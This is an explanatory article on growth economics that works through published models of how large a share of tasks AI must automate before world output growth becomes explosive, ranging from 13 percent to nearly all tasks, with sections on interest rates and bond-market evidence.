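# How much work AI must automate before economic growth becomes explosive

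## Growth, tasks and AI labour

Economists use growth models to work out how an economy would respond if AI took over human work. A growth model is a small set of equations that relates an economy's yearly output to its inputs and tracks how those inputs change over time. Economists have used these models to estimate how much of the work AI must do before growth becomes explosive, which in much of this literature means world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. Published estimates range from 13 percent of tasks to nearly all of them. Much of the spread comes from how economists count tasks and how they assume tasks combine to produce output.

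### Why growth is normally steady

The standard model has two inputs. Capital is the stock of machines, buildings and equipment, and labour is the work people do. The most common formula for combining them is the Cobb-Douglas production function:

*Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)*

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. One percent more capital raises output by α percent, and one percent more labour raises it by 1−α percent. In competitive markets, α and 1−α are also the shares of national income that go to capital and labour. The labour share, 1−α, is about 0.6 in rich economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report an average of 0.65 for American private business between 1950 and 2023. *A* is total factor productivity, which captures output that measured labour and capital do not account for, such as gains from better designs and methods. In the same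 American data it grew by 1.2 percent a year.

Capital grows when people invest some of what the economy produces. In this model, labour does not respond to output, which is why growth settles down. With a labour share of 0.6, doubling the capital stock while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 32 percent but doubles the number of machines that wear out and need replacing. Davidson (2021) gives the example of laptops in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* The first ones make people more productive, but eventually there is nobody left to use another.

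So if capital grows faster than output, each year's investment adds proportionally less to the capital stock, and capital growth slows until it matches output growth. Economists call this a balanced growth path. Output per worker then grows at *g*/(1−α), where *g* is the growth rate of total factor productivity. With the American figures, this is 1.2/0.65, or a little over 1.8 percent a year. That is close to the roughly 2 percent a year that Davidson reports for growth in income per person in the most advanced countries since 1900.

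### Work as a set of tasks

In 1998 the economist Joseph Zeira found a simple way to put automation into this formula. Aghion, Jones and Jones describe his approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Output comes from a list of tasks, each with its own weight. People do a task until it is automated, after which one unit of capital can do what one unit of labour did. Grouping the automated tasks together and the human ones together gives the Cobb-Douglas formula again, with α now the combined weight of the automated tasks. If every task has the same weight, α is the share of tasks that are automated, *f*.

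In this version, automation changes the long-run growth rate because 1−α is in the denominator. If productivity keeps growing at 1.2 percent a year, output per worker grows by 2 percent a year with 40 percent of tasks automated, 3 percent with 60 percent automated, and 12 percent with 90 percent automated. Growth of 30 percent a year requires automating 96 percent of tasks. Productivity improves at the same rate in all these cases, but with more automation, investment can supply more of the inputs to production. Each improvement in productivity therefore leads to more reinvestment.

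Zeira's formula fits history badly, though. Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries, so growth and the capital share ought both to have climbed, and for most of the twentieth century in the United States they were fairly stable. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have suggested one way out: people may invent new tasks about as fast as they automate old ones. Aghion and his co-authors instead change the rule for combining tasks, using a function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With equal weights it reads:

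*Y = A × (average of Xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

*Xᵢ* is the amount of task *i* done. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 1 the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. Tasks replace each other fairly easily when σ is above one, but when it is below one they are complements, and whichever task is scarce limits output.

The output gain from automating a given share of tasks depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In a two-task example, a law firm drafts documents and meets clients, with equal weight on each, and it starts with one unit of both and an output of 1. AI then automates drafting, which is half of the firm's tasks, and multiplies it by 100 while meetings stay the same. With an elasticity of 1 (Cobb-Douglas), output rises to the square root of 100, which is 10. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises to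 1.98, and even unlimited drafting could only bring it to 2. With an elasticity of 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use as their baseline, the limit is 1.35. With an elasticity of 2, output would reach about 30.

The example ignores workers' ability to move between tasks. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that halving the share of tasks only humans can do doubles the labour available for each remaining task. When tasks are complements, automation therefore works like an increase in workers' productivity. But it also spreads the existing machines over more tasks, so the benefit depends on having plenty of capital.

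### AI as labour that output can buy

Growth economists call an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable in almost every model. Davidson's central argument is that labour used to be accumulable too but no longer is, and that AI could make it so again.

When food was scarce, higher output let populations grow. Larger populations produced more ideas, which raised output further. While this feedback loop lasted, world economic growth rose, passing 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. But from about 1880, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, a change called the demographic transition. Extra output now made people richer and better educated but no longer increased the population. This broke the loop, and growth in income per person levelled off in the most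 advanced economies.

Suppose that software and robots can do any job a person can do, for less money. Total labour is then human labour plus AI labour, meaning the work of AI systems counted as the number of people it would take to do it. A country can't add ten million adults within a few years by investing more, but it can add AI labour by investing in chips, power stations and robots. Labour becomes accumulable, because output can be invested in AI labour, which produces more output. Davidson argues that because growth accelerated the last time labour was accumulable, we should by default expect it to accelerate if labour becomes accumulable again.

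In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate how strong this effect would be without technological progress. In their model, investment pays for both capital and AI workers. Doubling both inputs doubles output, so the diminishing returns that slow an ordinary economy do not occur. The growth rate then depends on the fraction of output saved and invested, *s*, and the cost of building the AI equivalent of one worker. With a labour share of 0.7, they calculate that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if that cost is below 150,000 dollars × *s*^(10/7).

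Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost per worker by assuming that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second and applying the hardware prices of the time. This gives about 15,000 dollars, low enough for a saving rate of 20 percent to suffice, which Western countries have managed in the past. But if the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, which is also within the range of estimates, the cost rises tenfold and the society would have to save everything it produces. Falling chip prices would lower the cost, since by their figures the price of a given amount of computing halves every two and a half years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and they say they do not strongly endorse its conclusion.

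They also raise a more basic objection. When population and output both double, the average person is no richer. AI workers do not count as consumers in measured output, so explosive growth would require each human's consumption to rise very quickly, which may be hard without new kinds of goods. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that consumption per person could still rise a good deal, because raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its wealthiest residents would need no new technology.

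Ideas make the feedback stronger. The economist Paul Romer pointed out in 1990 that an idea is non-rival, which means that one factory's use of a design does not stop another from using it. If a country doubled its factories and workers, output would therefore double with the same stock of designs, and it would more than double if the designs also improved. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Research is also labour, so an economy that can buy AI labour can buy more research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, separate an economic feedback loop, in which higher output finances more research, from a technological one, in which progress in one research field speeds up others.

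Working against this is the fact that ideas get harder to find. Call *r* the returns to research: the percentage by which a technology improves when cumulative research input rises by one percent. For the American economy as a whole, Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. Their condition for growth to keep accelerating is

*r + β > 1*

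where β is the percentage rise in output from one percent more of all the accumulable inputs used in production. The reasoning behind it is short. If an economy has one percent more output to invest, it can eventually have one percent more of the accumulable inputs, which adds β percent to output, and one percent more research, which adds another *r* percent. When the two together come to more than one percent, every round of investment makes the next one proportionally larger.

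When capital is the only accumulable input to production, β is about 0.35. Even if research effort rose fully in step with output, the sum would be 0.67 and the feedback would fade. If AI labour could replace people everywhere, β would be about 1 and the sum about 1.32. The dividing line, where the sum equals 1, is at β = 0.68, well short of full replacement. This figure assumes that research runs entirely on inputs that money can buy, so β would need to be higher if people still did most of the research.

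Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument does not depend on a lasting feedback. Suppose 10 percent of tasks stay human, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and machines supply practically unlimited amounts of everything else. Once workers have moved into the remaining tasks, output is 100 times higher. This is a one-off rise, but if it took 15 years, growth would average about 36 percent a year over that period. The weak point is the assumption that machines can supply practically unlimited amounts. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, and they consider this argument less robust than the other two.

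Some evidence supports the historical half of the case, in which population drove technology. The economist Michael Kremer found that five regions that had been isolated from each other ranked in the same order by technological level in 1500 as by population in 10,000 BCE. Davidson takes this as support, but grants that the ancient figures are very uncertain and that many accounts of the Industrial Revolution describe a single jump in growth, with no long acceleration before it. Growth around that time was also faster than predicted by a model that Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted to the whole record. Davidson put the probability that AI able to replace human workers would bring explosive growth at more than one third. That estimate is for AI that can do practically every job. It doesn't address how much automation short of that would make growth take off, which requires a way to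 measure the share of tasks AI has automated.

### What "share of tasks automated" can mean

The amount of work AI automates can mean the work it is able to do or the work firms use it for. Trammell and Korinek's task model shows why these can differ even when firms are perfectly rational. Automating every task that can be automated is efficient only if there is at least as much capital per automatable task as labour per remaining task. While computing power is scarce, people will keep doing some work that AI could do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task when the machine becomes cheaper than the worker, which may be long after the task could first be automated.

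Neither count measures how much AI contributes. Economists measure that with the output elasticity of AI labour, which is the percentage rise in output, or in effective labour, from one percent more AI labour. Effective labour is the combined result of all the tasks that make up "labour" in the model, whether people or machines do them. Benjamin Jones (2025), writing about research, likewise distinguishes between the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

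Automation's contribution can stay modest even as the share of tasks automated approaches 100 percent. Aghion and colleagues model an economy where a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated every year. Machines eventually do nearly every task, but so cheaply that capital's share of income levels off at about one third. The other two thirds goes to people for the few tasks left.

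Economists also use different baselines for the share of tasks that is automated. Jones and Tonetti include all tasks, even those that machines took over long ago. They count tilling the soil as a single task, done first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. By this measure, the automated share was well above zero before language models existed. Other economists count only the tasks people do today, so their automated share starts at zero. Jones and Tonetti also consider only the tasks people still do when they define the speed of automation, which is the fraction of those tasks that machines take over in a year. People keep inventing new and often more complex work, so Trammell and Korinek warn that extrapolating from lists of present-day tasks may make full automation look closer than it is.

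In a hypothetical economy with 100 equally weighted tasks, older machines do 40 and people do 60 before AI arrives. AI then becomes able to do 30 of those 60, but firms use it for 12.

| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI is able to do, out of those people did before AI | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| Tasks AI does, out of those people did before AI | 12 of 60 | 20% |
| Tasks AI does, out of all tasks | 12 of 100 | 12% |
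| Tasks AI or older machines do, out of all tasks | 52 of 100 | 52% |
| Tasks AI or older machines are able to do, out of all tasks | 70 of 100 | 70% |

If these tasks combine in the Cobb-Douglas way, one percent more AI labour raises effective labour by 0.20 percent and output by 0.12 percent, matching the second and third shares in the table. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the effects no longer match those shares. If AI does ten times as much of each of its 12 tasks as people do of each of theirs, one percent more AI labour raises effective labour by only about 0.02 percent, because the extra work goes to tasks that are already plentifully supplied.

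The threshold for explosive growth also depends on whether it is measured as a share of all tasks or only of those people do today. In this economy, machines already do 40 of the 100 tasks. If growth takes off once AI does 30 percent of the tasks people do today, AI would take over 18 more, bringing the automated share to 58 percent of all tasks.

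## Hyperbolic growth and growth above 20 or 30 percent a year

The share of tasks AI must automate before growth becomes explosive also depends on how "explosive" is defined. Some researchers define it as hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with output fast enough that output would reach infinity at a finite date. Others define it as growth above a fixed rate, usually 20 or 30 percent a year. An economy can meet one definition without meeting the other, since growth can be hyperbolic at 4 percent a year or constant at 35 percent.

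### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth has a constant rate. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year doubles about every 23 years, whatever its size. In double-exponential growth, the growth rate rises by a constant percentage each year. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises by a larger percentage each year, because it depends on output and output is growing faster and faster.

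A single equation covers the exponential and hyperbolic cases:

*dy/dt = a × y^(1+e)*

Here *y* is output, *dy/dt* is how much output rises per year, *a* sets the initial speed, and *e* is the strength of the feedback from output to growth. Dividing both sides by *y* gives the growth rate, *a × y^e*. If *e* is zero, the growth rate is always *a* and growth is exponential. If *e* is positive, each one percent rise in output raises the growth rate by *e* percent, and growth is hyperbolic. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same equation, and in their model *e* is positive whenever *r + β > 1*, the condition for accelerating growth given earlier.

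Solving the equation gives the time left before output would become infinite:

*time left = 1 / (e × current growth rate)*

If *e* is 0.5 and the economy is initially growing at 3 percent a year, output would become infinite after 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. Growth would reach 20 percent after about 57 years, with ten years left, and 30 percent some three years later. The table compares this path with exponential growth and with a double-exponential path whose growth rate rises by 1.5 percent a year, as the hyperbolic path's does at first.

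| Years from the start | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 20 | 3% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 40 | 3% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| 50 | 3% | 6.4% | 12% |
| 60 | 3% | 7.4% | 30% |

For the first 20 years, it would be hard to distinguish the two accelerating paths using growth statistics. On the hyperbolic path, growth takes 33 years to rise from 3 to 6 percent, another 17 to reach 12 percent and 8 more to reach 24 percent. Starting from 3 percent, nine tenths of the time until growth becomes infinite passes before it reaches 30 percent, whatever the value of *e*. Reaching 30 percent takes 30 years if *e* is 1, and 300 years if it is 0.1. Predicting when growth will become explosive therefore requires knowing the strength of the feedback as well as the threshold for hyperbolic growth.

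Roodman's model of long-run world output is hyperbolic. Davidson reports that its curve, extended forward, reaches infinity by 2047. The model's median date for the first year of growth above 30 percent is 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. Davidson doesn't trust these dates as forecasts, because the model assumes that higher output still leads to a larger population. World growth since 1960 has also been slower than the model predicts.

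### Why output never becomes infinite

Physics rules out infinite output, but Trammell and Korinek point out that it also rules out growth at a constant rate forever. They treat hyperbolic growth as a pattern an economy might follow until land, energy or another input runs short. Davidson likewise argues that a growth model can be useful within a limited range even if it gives absurd results beyond it.

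Energy use suggests how wide that range could be. Trammell and Korinek report that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the earth's surface. If energy use rose in proportion to output, output could grow about 5,000-fold before the economy needed all that sunlight. In the example above, output has grown 100-fold when growth reaches 30 percent, so this limit would still be some way off. Other limits, such as the time it takes to build power stations or mine metals, could come much sooner. The equation can show whether and how quickly growth would accelerate, but estimating where it would stop requires evidence from outside the model.

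Growth at a constant rate would reach the same energy limit. A 5,000-fold increase takes about 290 years at 3 percent a year and about 32 years at 30 percent.

### Where the 20 and 30 percent bars come from

Both thresholds come from a rough multiple of current growth. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in a draft report as AI that drives growth in world output to about 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the current rate of about 3 percent. Her colleague Davidson used the top of that range to define explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu adopted his figure but required output to be at least 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster doesn't count.

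The equations don't change at 20 or 30 percent, but growth that fast would be far outside historical experience. The highest long-run rate Davidson cites for a large economy is China's average of 9.5 percent a year between 1979 and 2018.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (world) | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 9.5% (China, 1979–2018) | 7.6 years | 2.5 times |
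| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

At China's rate, an economy grows about 34-fold in 39 years. At 30 percent a year, the same increase would take less than 14 years. China was also catching up by adopting methods that richer countries had already developed, which the world as a whole cannot do.

Davidson does not think the lack of precedent rules out 30 percent growth. Earlier tenfold rises in the world's growth rate had no precedent either, and people already manage businesses that grow by 30 percent a year. But the earlier rises took centuries or longer, so they are better evidence that growth can rise tenfold than that it can do so within a few decades.

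Growth can exceed 20 or 30 percent a year without being hyperbolic. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model without technological progress, growth settles at a constant rate, which can be above 30 percent. They also cite a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to about the rate at which computing capacity improves, which was then around 40 percent a year. The one-off burst of automation described earlier could also raise growth above 30 percent, but only temporarily.

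Thresholds based on different definitions of explosive growth are not directly comparable. The 13 percent threshold in one 2026 model marks the start of hyperbolic growth, while the results from GATE, a 2025 simulation, give the automated shares at which growth passes 20 and 30 percent a year.

### Trammell and Korinek's classes of growth

In the February 2023 version of their review, Trammell and Korinek sort the long-run effects of AI on growth into four classes by what happens to the growth rate. The cases in the table come from the models they survey.

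| Class | Growth rate | A case that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | Falls, perhaps below zero | AI makes inventions so easy to copy that firms have little reason to pay for research |
| Permanent increase | Rises to a higher constant level | Machines can do all production, but production also needs a fixed supply of land |
| Type I explosion | Rises without limit, while output stays finite at every date | Machines can do all production and keep getting better at building more machines |
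| Type II explosion | Becomes infinite at a finite date | Machines can do both production and research |

Trammell and Korinek call growth a Type II explosion when it is hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate is proportional to a positive power of the quantity that is growing. Their 2025 revision drops the numbered types and calls the accelerating cases double-exponential or hyperbolic.

Double-exponential growth arises when machines replace workers in production and technology improves at a constant rate. If each machine can build one more machine in a year, and better technology lets each build two the next year, the number of machines doubles in the first year and triples in the second. The growth rate rises as fast as the technology improves. Growth becomes hyperbolic if the growing stock of machines also speeds up research, because the technology then improves faster and faster.

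The classes don't indicate how fast growth is at any moment. In the case with land, Trammell and Korinek find that long-run growth equals the growth rate of productivity divided by land's share of income. They assume that share is 5 percent, so output grows 20 times as fast as productivity. If productivity grew at the American rate of 1.2 percent a year, output would grow by 24 percent a year. Their classification calls this only a "permanent increase", but it exceeds the 20 percent threshold and would transform an economy within a decade. This result assumes that other inputs can substitute for scarce land to some extent. If they can't, the scarcity of land eventually stops growth.

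### Interest rates under fast growth

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders would demand high interest rates. Economists describe this with a standard saving condition:

*i = ρ + η × g*

Here *i* is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per head. Impatience, *ρ*, is the rate at which people discount the future only because it comes later. Curvature, *η*, is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when consumption rises by one percent. If consumption grows at *g*, the lender gets richer, so an extra dollar loses *η × g* of its value to the lender each year. It loses another *ρ* because of impatience, and the interest rate has to make up for both losses.

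*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses an impatience of 1 percent and a curvature of 1 as its benchmark. Growth of 1 percent per head then implies a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent implies 31 percent. Estimates of curvature vary widely, and economists usually choose values from 0.5 to 5. The table covers the lower part of that range.

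| Consumption growth per head | Curvature 0.5 | Curvature 1 | Curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% | 21% | 41% |
| 30% | 16% | 31% | 61% |

The formula is exact only for continuously compounded rates. With yearly compounding, the highest figure in the table would be 71 percent. The growth thresholds refer to total world output, while the formula uses consumption per head. Population growth makes little difference at these rates, but consumption could grow more slowly than output for years if a society invested a rising share of its output.

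Growth could keep accelerating even if people saved less. When machines can do all the work, the interest rate equals the return on machines, so lenders earn more as the technology improves. Trammell and Korinek show that if the curvature of the utility function is constant, saving can't fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

### Bond markets as a test of expectations

If very fast growth means very high interest rates, long-term bond yields should be high when investors expect such growth. Chow and colleagues first made this argument in a forum post, where they noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Low rates also suggest that investors don't expect human extinction, since people who did would have little reason to save,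 and less saving would push rates up.

The test is weak when investors see fast growth as possible but unlikely. With impatience of 1 percent and curvature of 1, a 30-year bond pays 2 percent if investors are certain that consumption per head will grow by 1 percent a year. It would pay 11.7 percent if they were certain that growth would be 1 percent a year for 20 years and then 30 percent a year for ten. If they gave this faster path a probability of one half, and the slow path the rest, the bond would pay 4.1 percent. At a probability of one tenth, it would pay only 2.3 percent. Investors would be so rich on the faster path that the bond's payout would hardly matter to them, so its price depends mostly on the slow path.

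Hyperbolic growth could also go unnoticed if it started slowly. In the earlier example, where growth begins at 3 percent and reaches 30 percent after 60 years, it averages only 4 percent over the first 30 years. With a curvature of 1, a 30-year bond would pay only one percentage point more than it would under steady 3 percent growth.

The test also requires expected growth to affect interest rates in practice. Earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship, but Chow and colleagues argue that many of these studies relied on poor estimates of expected inflation. Using inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts from 89 countries instead, they found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. Their sample contains nothing close to sustained growth of 20 or 30 percent a year, so applying the relationship to explosive growth is a long extrapolation.

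Some economists dispute the link between growth and interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues acknowledge several exceptions to the link. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar may stay valuable even as consumption rises. People who care only about how much they consume relative to others would have no reason to save less if everyone got richer together. Greater uncertainty about growth can also lower interest rates, because people save more to protect themselves against bad outcomes.

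Interest rates could also rise for reasons other than expected growth. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to take over paid work and the wealthiest to control most of the AI labour. The households therefore compete to build up wealth before AI arrives. In the baseline scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition.

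Long-term bond yields have fallen around major AI releases, contrary to the simplest prediction. The July 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) studies American government bonds around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The average fall exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

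In a standard model with a curvature of 2, the average release corresponds to a fall of about 0.05 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth. Investors may also have come to see extinction or limitless abundance as less likely. But Andrews and Farboodi note that yields could fall even if investors expected faster growth. The gains from AI might go mainly to wealthy people who save much of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers another explanation, which is that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and makes its debt safer.

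The response also seems to depend on who can use the model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. That difference would be hard to explain by the pace of AI improvement alone.

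## A 13 percent threshold when no task is a bottleneck

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper from May 2026 (no. 35155), gives the lowest published threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that growth becomes explosive, by which they mean hyperbolic, if AI does 13 percent of the tasks in every part of the economy, including research.

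In 1966, the mathematician Irving John Good wrote that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Aghion and colleagues later expressed this idea as an equation in which a machine's capability grows at a rate that depends on how capable it already is. One number in the equation determines whether growth fades or runs to infinity. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for the economics site VoxEU, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues argue that this number combines several competing forces. Their model separates them so that economists can estimate each one.

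### How output becomes AI labour

The model has one sector that produces goods and services and three that do research. Production follows the Cobb-Douglas formula from earlier, *Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)*, except that *L* is now effective labour, which combines the work of people and AI. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks that make up labour, then

*L = (AI labour)^f × (human labour)^(1−f)*

One percent more AI labour therefore raises effective labour by *f* percent, however much AI labour there already is. Each research sector combines people and AI in the same way, but the automated share can differ between sectors.

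General research raises *A*, the productivity of the whole economy. Hardware research raises the amount of computing power that a given investment buys. Software research raises the amount of work that AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. AI labour is then

*AI labour = computing power × software*

AI labour rises eightfold if an economy doubles its spending on chips, each dollar buys twice as much computing power, and better software halves the computing power needed for each job.

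Research becomes harder as technology advances. Luk (2025), in *Discussion of “Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?”*, a conference presentation on an earlier version of the paper, gives the equation for general research:

*growth rate of A = v × L^λ × A^(φ−1)*

Here *L* is the effective labour in research, *v* is a constant, and the exponent λ measures how strongly additional research effort speeds up progress. Because φ is below one, the growth rate of *A* falls as *A* rises unless research effort rises too. For *A* to grow at a constant rate, λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal (1−φ) times the growth rate of *A*. So in the long run, each one percent of growth in research effort produces *r* = λ/(1−φ) percent of growth in technology, where *r* is the returns to research.

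### Why the feedback loops add up

Growth is hyperbolic in this model if

*f_Y + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A/(1−α) > 1*

The letters *Y*, *S*, *H* and *A* stand for production, software research, hardware research and general research. Each *f* is the share of tasks AI does in that sector, and each *r* is the returns to research there.

Each term measures how much one percent more AI labour now eventually increases AI labour through one sector. In software research, one percent more AI labour raises research effort by *f_S* percent, which improves software by *f_S × r_S* percent. AI labour then rises by the same percentage, because better software gets more work out of every existing chip. Hardware research works similarly, except that better designs have no effect until someone buys the new chips.

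The production loop runs through investment. One percent more AI labour raises output directly by (1−α) × *f_Y* percent. People invest part of the extra output in ordinary capital, which eventually multiplies the direct gain by 1/(1−α), for a total gain of *f_Y* percent once capital has caught up. If the share of output that goes to chips stays the same, the economy then has *f_Y* percent more computing power.

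General research affects AI labour in the same way. It improves *A* by *f_A × r_A* percent, and reinvestment again multiplies the effect by 1/(1−α). That factor therefore appears in the last term of the condition but cancels out of the first.

AI labour is several quantities multiplied together, so small percentage changes in each add up to the percentage change in AI labour. An economy can therefore pass the threshold even if no single loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

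Davidson and colleagues use a labour share of 0.6 and returns of about 1 for software research, 5 for hardware research and 0.32 for general research. With these values, if AI does 10 or 20 percent of the tasks in every sector, one percent more AI labour leads to the following gains in AI labour.

| Source of the gain | AI does 10% of tasks | AI does 20% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.10% | 0.20% |
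| Software research | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Hardware research | 0.50% | 1.00% |
| General research | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Total | 0.75% | 1.51% |

At 10 percent automation, a 1 percent increase in AI labour leads to a further increase of 0.75 percent, then one of 0.57 percent, and the increases keep shrinking toward zero. At 20 percent automation, each increase is about one and a half times as large as the one before.

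The condition is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's rule that growth accelerates when *r + β* is above 1. Their dividing line of β = 0.68 assumes that research runs entirely on inputs money can buy. Without its software and hardware terms, Davidson and colleagues' model gives hyperbolic growth once AI does all general research and 47 percent of production tasks. With a capital share of 0.4, that is the same as a β of 0.68. If AI instead does equal shares of production and general research, the threshold is 65 percent. Adding back the software and hardware terms, which represent the two loops that improve AI itself, lowers the threshold to 13 percent.

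### Where the 13 percent comes from

If AI does the same share of tasks in all four sectors, that share can be taken outside the sum:

*f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.32/0.6) > 1*

The bracket adds up to 7.53, so *f* must exceed 1/7.53, or about 13 percent. The same method gives the thresholds for automation in only some sectors.

| Where AI does tasks | Sum in the bracket | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Production and all three kinds of research | 7.53 | 13% |
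| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research and production | 2 | 50% |
| Software research only | 1 | about 100% |

Davidson and colleagues take the returns to research from past data. For general research and hardware, they use work by Bloom and colleagues, who compared technological progress with the research effort behind it. For software, they use estimates of progress in language models, where the computing power needed to train a model to a given performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012. A return of about 1 means software has improved roughly in proportion to the research that went into it.

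The return to software research hardly affects the 13 percent threshold. Halving the return from 1 to 0.5 would raise the threshold to 14 percent, and doubling it to 2 would lower the threshold to 12 percent. The return matters much more if AI automates only software research. In that case, even complete automation would not make growth explosive if the return were slightly below 1. Other estimates of the return differ considerably.

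The 13 percent is a share of the tasks people did before AI. In the hypothetical economy from earlier, where people do 60 of 100 tasks and older machines do the rest, AI would need to take over about eight. It would have to actually do those tasks, since unused AI adds nothing to output or research. In a competitive Cobb-Douglas economy, a task's weight equals its share of wages, so AI that took over 13 percent of the activities on a list of work activities would fall short of the threshold if those activities were mostly brief or badly paid.

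AI must reach that share in research as well as in production. If it did 13 percent of production tasks and no research, the sum would be only 0.13. Without automating any research, AI would have to do every production task to bring the sum to 1.

### The importance of hardware research

Hardware research contributes 5 of the 7.53 in the bracket, or about two thirds. An extra percentage point of automation in hardware research counts five times as much as one in production and about nine times as much as one in general research. The VoxEU column gives a ratio of about ten for hardware research over production, which doesn't match the paper's condition.

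The high value reflects the history of computer chips. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. If the return to research is 5, research input has to grow only about 7 percent a year to maintain that pace. In the whole economy, with a return of 0.32, research input would have to nearly triple every year for productivity to improve at the same pace.

Luk, of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's research department, identified the hardware return as the main reason for the low threshold. He calculated that a hardware return of 2 would raise the threshold from 13 to about 22 percent. The table extends his calculation.

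| Returns to hardware research | Threshold if AI does equal shares everywhere |
|---|---|
| 5 | 13% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 1 | 28% |
| Any value, but people do all hardware research | 40% |

In the last row, the 40 percent applies to the other three sectors. Chips would still improve, but AI would not speed up that improvement, so hardware research would not be part of the feedback loop.

The return of 5 might not hold, because, as Luk points out, research input is hard to measure and the returns may change over time. The estimate comes from decades in which research input grew slowly and chipmakers could keep shrinking transistors. An AI-driven expansion would increase research input much faster, and it might come after the easiest gains from shrinking had run out. Hardware research also depends on laboratories and fabrication plants, so 13 percent of its tasks could be harder to automate than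 13 percent of the tasks in writing software.

Even with a hardware return of 1, which is lower than any history of Moore's law would suggest, the feedback would still make growth hyperbolic with well under half of all tasks automated. But the threshold could be anywhere from 13 to 40 percent, so automating 25 percent of tasks, for example, might or might not be enough.

### Growth below the threshold

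AI could speed up growth a good deal before growth became hyperbolic. Davidson and colleagues find that automating 8 percent of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

Without AI, long-run growth in the model depends on how fast the human workforce grows, because more people can do more research. AI amplifies this growth. With 8 percent of tasks automated, each percent of extra AI labour leads to another 0.60 percent, then 0.36, then 0.22. Together with the original one percent, these gains add up to about 2.5 percent. People do only 92 percent of the tasks by then, which reduces their own contribution slightly. If human labour grows at the same rate in every sector, long-run growth is multiplied by

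*(1 − f) / (1 − 7.53 × f)*

This simplified formula gives a doubling point of about 7 percent, close to the paper's 8 percent. The next table applies the formula to an economy that would grow by 3 percent a year without AI.

| Share of tasks AI does | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 5% | 4.6% |
| 8% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 10.9% |
| 12% | 27.5% |

Going from zero to 8 percent automation adds about 4 percentage points to growth, while going from 10 to 12 percent adds more than 16. Growth passes 20 percent a year when AI does about 11.5 percent of tasks, and 30 percent when it does about 12.1 percent. In this version of the model, the choice of definition for explosive growth therefore changes the threshold by less than two percentage points.

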